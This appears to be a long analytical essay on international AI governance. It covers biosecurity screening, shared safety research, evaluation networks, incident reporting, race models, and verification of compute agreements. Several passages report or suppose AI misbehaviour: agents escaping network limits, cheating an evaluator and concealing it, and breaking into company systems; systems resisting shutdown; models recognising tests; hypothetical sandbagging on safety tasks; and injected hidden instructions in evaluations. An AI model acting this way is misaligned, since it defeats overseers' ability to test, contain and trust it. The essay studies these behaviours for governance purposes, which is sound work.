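Much resilience work doesn't require an international body. A bank that secures its own computers gets most of the benefit itself, and private money is available for some of the rest. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists defence against engineered pandemics and the security of critical systems among the first four areas the foundation will fund. Kapoor and Narayanan write mostly about the United States, so we have to infer the role of international institutions from the measures they recommend.

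Screening of DNA orders is the clearest case for international rules because, as with chips, a buyer refused by one company can order from another that does not check. Screening therefore needs a common standard, help for companies and countries that cannot meet it, and a way to find out who is not complying. A government that chose resilience over nonproliferation for AI would still need supplier controls, but on biological materials.

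Software threats need a different response. Hospitals in many countries run the same programs, so a flaw found in one country is usually a danger in all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan want the US government to build early-warning systems and pass information quickly to those who must act on it. An international body could do the same between countries and help poorer ones install patches. It could decide where to help first using a method such as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which assesses a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI.

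Defenders also need capable models, so distributing access is a security measure. Ho and colleagues suggest that an internationally run project could use its own advanced systems to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and give experts a head start in studying new threats. They think this would be especially useful if falling costs let many actors train dangerous models. The project's systems would also be dangerous if stolen or misused, so it would need strong security for its weights and careful checks on its users.

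A single agency modelled on the IAEA would suit this work badly. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators over one, and the tasks belong to different fields: public health, computer security, policing and biotechnology. They admit that cooperation among these fields is difficult and that the US federal government has done little of it. Among states, the difficulty would vary with the task, because neglecting the security of hospital computers mainly endangers a country's own patients, while letting companies sell DNA without screening endangers people in other countries too.

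## Misalignment: shared safety research, evaluation and incident reporting

A company that screens every customer and protects its model from theft can still build a system that pursues the wrong goals. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing goals into its code, so they have to infer from its actions what it has learned to aim for. The mistake was easy to see when the CoastRunners boat circled in its lagoon, but a more capable system might learn a flawed goal that still produces good behaviour in every situation its developers think to test.

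For this reason, people who fear misalignment usually ask for knowledge before controls. Export licences and customer checks keep dangerous tools away from people who mean harm, but a developer who means well and takes great care can still build a misaligned system. A regulator could order the developer to make its systems safe but could not explain how. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, a UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control. The panel also found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

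A reliable alignment method found in one laboratory would help every developer who adopted it, which is why AI Impacts classed the technical problem as a single-best-effort good. International bodies could fund research into such methods, evaluate particular systems, and collect reports of the failures that still occur. This work helps only if developers have time to use what they learn and choose to do so. People who expect the research to come too late want governments to halt development instead.

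### A CERN for AI safety

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would need a lot of computing power, engineers to run large experiments, and access to the best models through agreements with the companies that own them. It would produce methods for building and using advanced AI reliably, which developers anywhere could adopt. Ho and colleagues expect governments and companies that already worry about the risk to start the project, but would like many more countries to join later so that developers around the world recognise its results.

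CERN's members share its costs roughly in proportion to their national incomes, which lets physicists from small countries use machines that their governments could not afford alone. Safety experiments on the largest models are also expensive, so the project may meet Barrett's condition for pooling money. But large scientific collaborations can be slow. ITER, a fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together in France, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. If a safety laboratory had similar delays, the models it was preparing to study would be out of use before it was ready.

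Access to models may be harder to get than money. Unlike CERN, which owns its accelerators, the Safety Project would depend on companies for the models it studied. A researcher with deep access could copy the weights, or learn enough about a model's design and training to help a competitor reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, security screening and controlled research environments, but accept that companies might still refuse or admit only a few people. Restricting access also limits the research, because someone who can only send questions to a model can't study the calculations that produce its answers. The project could examine open-weight models without permission, which would be enough for many experiments but not for studying faults that appear first in the most capable systems.

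The project could also make companies less safe by hiring away their safety researchers, who can object to a design before the company builds it. Dual appointments would reduce this loss but make it harder to protect each company's secrets. Ho and colleagues hope the project's prestige and equipment would attract people who do not yet work on safety. The more of its staff it recruits from that group, the fewer safety researchers it would take from companies.

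### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely. It also makes the model better at following instructions, and so more useful and valuable.

Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work adds little to capability, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They find other work much harder to separate from capability, including alignment research itself, reliability improvements, and ways of supervising systems whose work is too complex or too plentiful for people to check unaided.

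The AI Safety Project would struggle to share its results safely, because the research that most needs a large shared laboratory mostly also advances AI capabilities. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. A safety laboratory could not safely promise to publish everything, but a secret method would not help developers who never see it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on safety advances, or that laboratories could disclose the main principles and withhold sensitive details. Partial disclosure might work for a method that is simple to describe, but a developer would struggle to apply a complicated one with many of the details missing.

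Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may invest less in safety if they expect to have to give the results away. Some developers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research, a practice known as "safety-washing". A large international fund for safety research would give them one more reason to do so, so it would need experts who could tell the two apart.

### What rivals can safely share

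Rival states have sometimes shared safety technology, even though they have the most to lose from sharing research. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and American engineers could explain the early devices without revealing how their weapons worked.

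Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety where cooperation might be similarly safe, with the United States and China as their main example. They asked whether work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. The table summarizes their answers.

| Area of cooperation | Advances capabilities everywhere? | Helps a rival catch up? | Exposes secrets? | Lets a partner do damage? |
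|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable in many cases | Possibly, if inspectors see hardware or security systems | Possibly, through a hidden backdoor |
| Shared protocols | No, if they codify existing knowledge | Very little | Little, if they avoid sensitive topics | Not directly, but states may bend standards to their own interests |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, though the added effect may be small | Possibly, but rivals would find it hard to gain a lead unnoticed | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
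| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, for some testing techniques | Yes, for cyber or weapons tests; little for tests of bias | Little for shared test questions, more for joint testing |

Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking a claim, for example about how much computing a developer used in a training run. Cooperating on them is relatively low-risk because a check can confirm or refute one fact without revealing much else. The Open Skies Treaty used the same principle when it let members' unarmed aircraft photograph one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents, are also relatively low-risk because they mostly record what all parties already know. Evaluations are riskier, partly because testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance on dangerous tasks, and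 a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation in four areas, none of which is alignment research, and left the benefits to later research. Their ranking therefore identifies what rivals can share most safely, which may not be what would do most to prevent misalignment. For example, confirming how much computing power a rival used matters a great deal to someone who fears a race, but it does not make the rival's model any safer.

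Some narrower items on their list would help more directly, such as a common definition of an AI incident and shared criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will identify and manage dangerous capabilities. Rivals could also test the monitoring systems that watch AI agents at work. Bucknall and colleagues think this would avoid many of the risks of testing the models themselves.

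### The international evaluation network

Governments have cooperated extensively on evaluation, but mostly with friendly countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, does not include China. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

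The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* sets out the network's original plans, including joint tests, common testing practices and help for other countries, all qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". The network cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. It needs models, test tasks and skilled staff to produce methods and evidence, which others then have to act on. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the members dropped "safety" from the name after talks in San Diego and made Britain the coordinator.

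*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint test, in which every member except the United States took part. The test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In the part Singapore led, the institutes tested two models on about 160 tasks, written in English and translated into eight other languages. In some tasks, the researchers asked the agent outright to commit fraud or steal private data. In others, they hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

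The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best scores reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rates also mix safety with skill. On innocent tasks, an agent failed if it refused or could not operate its tools, and such breakdowns occurred about 30 per cent of the time in English. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. The team working in Farsi saw models begin harmful tasks but fail to finish them, and expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

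Two further models graded the agents' work alongside human graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The grading models were usually too lenient, but sometimes too strict. On English tasks in which a hidden instruction told the agent to leak data, the Japanese team found that human graders passed one agent 84 per cent of the time, while a grading model passed it only 28 per cent of the time. Errors this large matter because evaluators increasingly rely on automated grading when there are too many records for people to read.

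The exercise was mainly about methods. In a separate strand on cybersecurity, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same tests repeatedly, changing one setting at a time, such as the agent's tools or the amount of text it could process. They wanted to see how much each setting affected the score, because two institutes that use different settings can get different results for the same model. The Singapore and Korean institutes followed up with a joint evaluation (2026) of data leaks during ordinary use. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

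The fraud and data-leak tests reveal more about misuse and clumsiness than about misalignment, because they weren't designed to find out whether an agent would pursue its own goal against its user's wishes. However, the graders noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Sometimes an agent carried out a harmful task while warning against doing the same in the real world. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this apparent awareness to unrealistic tools, but some agents seemed to conclude that they were in a simulation without such clues.

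### When a model recognises the test

A model's ability to recognise simulations matters most in alignment evaluations, which typically give the model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, the result is a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

Passing a safety test could be much weaker evidence of alignment if models can recognise tests. Suppose that before testing there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. A misaligned model passes every scenario it recognises as a test and fails 60 per cent of the others. If it recognises none of them, passing one scenario lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 to 4.3 per cent. If it recognises 96 per cent, it fails only 2.4 per cent of all scenarios, and a pass lowers the chance only from 10 to 9.8 per cent.

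More testing can make up for some of this. A hundred scenarios would catch such a model about nine times out of ten if recognising one scenario did not make it more likely to recognise the others. In practice it probably would, because scenarios from the same designers tend to share giveaways.

A model can recognise a test without hiding anything, because it may behave exactly as it would otherwise. The significance of this recognition also depends on how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that always thought it might be under test would have the same reason to behave well everywhere. To learn how often a model suspects a test and whether that changes its behaviour, evaluators need companies' records of real use as well as their own tests.

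A model might also do less than it can. Suppose a model completes 16 per cent of coding tasks described as capabilities research but only 10 per cent of equally hard tasks described as safety research, and does not disclose that it is holding back.

Such a gap would harm both evaluation and shared research. The lower score would understate what the model can do, so a rule requiring extra safeguards above a certain score might not apply when it should. A laboratory that used the model for research would get about three-eighths less done on safety tasks than on matched capabilities tasks, perhaps without noticing. Evaluators could look for the gap by giving a model the same kind of task under different descriptions.

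Other measurements also have weaknesses. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions probes that a model learns to evade, tests that use far less computing power than real deployment, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before release comes too late for those risks.

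One response is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks every frontier company to do this. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose how much access they had, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them examine training practices and serious incidents as well as finished models.

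Government testers need independence as well. The American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports by November 2026, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). An international network can compare only the results its members share, and many of the developers whose models most need testing are in the United States.

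### Learning from incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

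On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's 40 members drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said the breach combined, in a real system, three things that researchers had long feared: agents with a misaligned goal, the capability to act on it, and surroundings that let them do so.

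The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood or timing. It also did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable, since stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. The panel made no recommendations but reviewed how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger. The breach is also a reason to keep testing. These agents misbehaved during tests, so tests can still expose serious faults if developers contain the agents properly.

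Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of alignment and neglected the established remedy of holding companies liable. The diagnosis affects what an institution should do. If the agents acquired harmful goals in training, researchers have to discover how to prevent that, but if the company was careless about security, a court or regulator can act without any advance in alignment research.

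The two explanations are compatible, and the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes both. It describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and training that can give agents their own goals as the graver concern. Weak security gave the agents the opportunity, but it does not explain why they tried to conceal their cheating. Liability could make companies contain their agents better while researchers work on the training problem.

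The panel argues for international cooperation because AI failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. The aviation industry learned this in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines until the United States created one in 1976.

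An equivalent for AI would need a common definition of an incident, reports from developers, and analysts whom the developers trusted with confidential information. It would warn other developers, advise on repairs and compile statistics on which failures were becoming more common. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Members would have to agree which incidents to report, in how much detail and to whom. A warning would need enough detail to be useful, but too much could help an attacker exploit the same flaw.

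Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, because a report can lead to lawsuits or lost customers. American aviation deals with this by having pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could have similar protection when they report near misses, but reports and independent investigations would be compulsory when an agent breaks into someone else's systems. This would preserve much of the liability that Tucker and colleagues want.

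Aviation is a less helpful model for detecting incidents. A pilot who has nearly hit a mountain usually knows it, but a developer can report only what it has noticed, and the agents at OpenAI tried to hide what they had done. Reporting therefore depends on good monitoring inside each company, and probably on outside investigators with access to its records. The UN panel has members from every region, but it had to work from what the companies and METR disclosed. China is not part of the evaluation network, though the network does have technical staff. Either body would need more members or more access to learn of most serious incidents.

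## Racing between states and companies: verification and joint development

A developer that pauses to fix a fault in its system may let a rival get ahead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Governments face similar pressure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to be retreating from ambitious safety rules to avoid falling behind the other country.

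The incentives to race can form a prisoners' dilemma, as with Barrett's polluted lake. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Both then race and get 1 each. A law can restrain all the companies in one country, but each state will hold back only if it can tell whether the others are doing the same.

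Some researchers dispute these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is not in a state's own interest, because racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, suggest that self-interest could even lead states to a moratorium. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

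If a rival will release a dangerous AI system anyway, and a disaster would hit everyone equally, a state that holds back would suffer the disaster too. The size of the disaster then gives the state no reason to wait, and only the prize for coming first affects its choice. Whether danger restrains a race therefore depends on whether one state's restraint changes what its rival does, and an agreement is a way to make sure that it does.

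### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

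A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team with no skill and no precautions beats the most skilled team taking every precaution. If μ is 10, the most skilled team usually wins, and precautions reduce a team's chance of winning only slightly.

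Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected benefit is εse/μ. But the team's own system also becomes more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The benefit and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, while a greater role for skill lowers it.

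If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care because they are likely to win anyway.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

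The table applies the three formulas to four cases and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Between bitter rivals in a race where skill matters (the second row), the risk is 15 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and rises to 30 per cent if all capabilities are published. Publication makes a reckless winner possible whenever the top two teams are close in capability, rather than only when all the teams happen to be weak. With less enmity and a smaller role for skill (the third row), publication lowers the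 risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

### When openness helps

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are each state's capability minus its safety level, e is now the base of natural logarithms, and m is how decisive a small lead is. A state whose k is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

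More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. States that learn of each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness lowers the risk when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6 and raises it above that. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect studied only the extreme case, where the slightest lead is enough to win.

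Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By the time it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. Accurate information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The launch publicly showed that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead, which led the United States to speed up a programme it had not treated as urgent.

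These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because each had many other causes. The missile buildup also fits the model only loosely, since much of it involved producing more of an existing weapon, while the model describes a race to develop a new one first.

They also find that both states take less care if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI developers are in this position if an agent can escape during training, as the one at OpenAI did, since a laboratory can then cause harm without being in the lead.

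For an international institution, the main lesson is that publishing who is ahead is different from checking who is complying with an agreement. A scientific body that ranked countries by their progress could make a close race worse. Neither model includes agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays another role when agreements are possible, because each state can then base its behaviour on what it learns about the other's.

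### How good verification has to be

Suppose a state has promised to limit its AI development and is considering whether to cheat. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains g. If others catch it, it loses L, which includes sanctions and the end of the agreement. If p is the chance of detection, the state does better by complying when

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × g, which is the same as p ≥ g / (g + L).

If a state would lose L = 40 when caught cheating and gain g = 10 when not caught, inspectors need a detection chance of 10/50, or 0.2, to deter cheating. If winning the race would be decisive, so that g = 360, the required chance rises to 360/400, or 0.9. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of gain to loss matters. The more decisive a state thinks winning would be, the better verification must be to deter it.

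A heavier penalty could make up for weaker inspection. With g = 360, a detection chance of 0.5 would be enough if L were raised from 40 to 360. But a state that gains a decisive advantage by cheating may have little to fear from sanctions. If it could avoid half the original penalty, L would fall from 40 to 20 and the required chance would rise to about 0.95. Detection must therefore come early enough for the other states to respond.

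Beliefs about misalignment also change the calculation. Suppose a government values a secretly built superintelligence at 360 but thinks there is an even chance that a rushed system would escape its control, a loss it values at 340. Its expected gain from cheating is half of 360 minus half of 340, or 10, and a detection chance of 0.2 is again enough. Shared research on the danger could therefore reduce the need for inspection as much as a great improvement in the inspectors' equipment, but only if it convinces the government that is tempted to cheat.

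### What inspectors would check

The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) describes a trusted verification system as potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI. Two longer studies from July 2025, one by researchers at RAND and elsewhere and the other led from Oxford, set out how such a system might work.

In the RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the declared computation produced the declared model and its outputs, whether the model has the properties that the agreement requires, whether all the work done at known data centres is accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden a data centre or a large collection of chips. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could eventually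 answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and look for conflicts with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
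| Analog sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, and trusted computers check that the declared work is real and accounts for the total | Needs new sensors and separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
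| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

If each layer had a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers worked independently, all six together would have a 90 per cent chance, which would meet the stricter target above. In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

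In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) focus on data centres. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites, that methods improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Even so, they think states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and that can analyse sensitive material without revealing it.

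To let inspectors check a training run, the developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between copies. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random. The jointly inspected data centre would repeat the training for each chosen interval and compare the result with the next saved copy. The inspectors would learn only whether the two match, so they would never see the model itself.

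Random checks of this kind can be very effective. If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, 23 checks have about a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and 230 checks, which a computer can manage, have about a 90 per cent chance. But checking declared work cannot uncover an undeclared data centre. To find one, states have to rely on chip records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers.

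### Which tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 tools for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Governments could already use physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use. Tracking chips' location by the timing of their replies would need further engineering but no basic research. Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and hardware off-switches still need research and development. Treaties between rivals would most need these less mature tools.

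The details explain why the ratings differ so much. In one set of tests, software that analysed power, network and processor use identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests were done in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer who disguises training. Electricity monitoring can reveal a large computing site, but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nvidia's H100 chip can produce a signed record of its software, but its protected mode does not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

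Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Over those five and a half to eight years, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the controls everywhere.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic partly because their plan does not depend on a new generation of chips. Baker and colleagues also think engineers could fit some network taps and sensors to existing data centres. Until substantial research has been done, though, cheats could probably get round both these devices and the on-chip tools. They think whistleblower programmes could start now. A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore begin with inspectors and protected employees, and limit the agreement to what these people can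 confirm.

Ansari also argues that verification need not be perfect. An IAEA seal on a container of uranium does not stop anyone from opening it, but inspectors will notice if the seal is broken. Chips could meet a similar standard, where the owner can tamper with a device but cannot hide the tampering. This is enough for deterrence, provided that other states treat a broken seal as seriously as a violation.

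Verification has its own dangers, since inspectors might steal a model, and a system that can see into every large data centre would give its managers considerable power. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. Baker and colleagues would also restrict the checks to very large projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Harack and colleagues doubt that even five years of work would achieve more than limited verification of AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies do not want rivals to examine them.

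### Deciding what to limit

Inspectors can confirm that a developer stayed below a limit, but the limit may have little to do with danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an ideal agreement might allow a project only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Because the science of AI safety is too immature for that, the paper instead uses the amount of computing used in training, which becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve.

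OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, shared limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 23 November 2026). A week after that report, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, made the proposal part of a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

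Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

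A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing, because perplexity also falls when a better training method achieves more with the same chips. A METR member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for slowing development.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of modern training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and completing tasks.

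oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the other two drawbacks. Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they organise training or format the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary also lists losses and general capability index scores for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index (higher means more capable) |
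|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit at a loss of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models over time and found that, at a fixed perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers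 who could no longer improve prediction would spend more on other ways to improve their models.

According to oaoage, Anthropic would combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure consistently across companies. Even loss figures are not directly comparable now, because each company calculates them with its own code. A shared limit would need a common test text that no developer had seen, and inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company later used. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

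Publishing the scores also reveals who is ahead. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify that. Under the race models, this disclosure could raise the risk if the companies are close and a small lead is decisive. A trusted inspector who reported only whether each company was within the limit would avoid most of this problem.

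### Joint development

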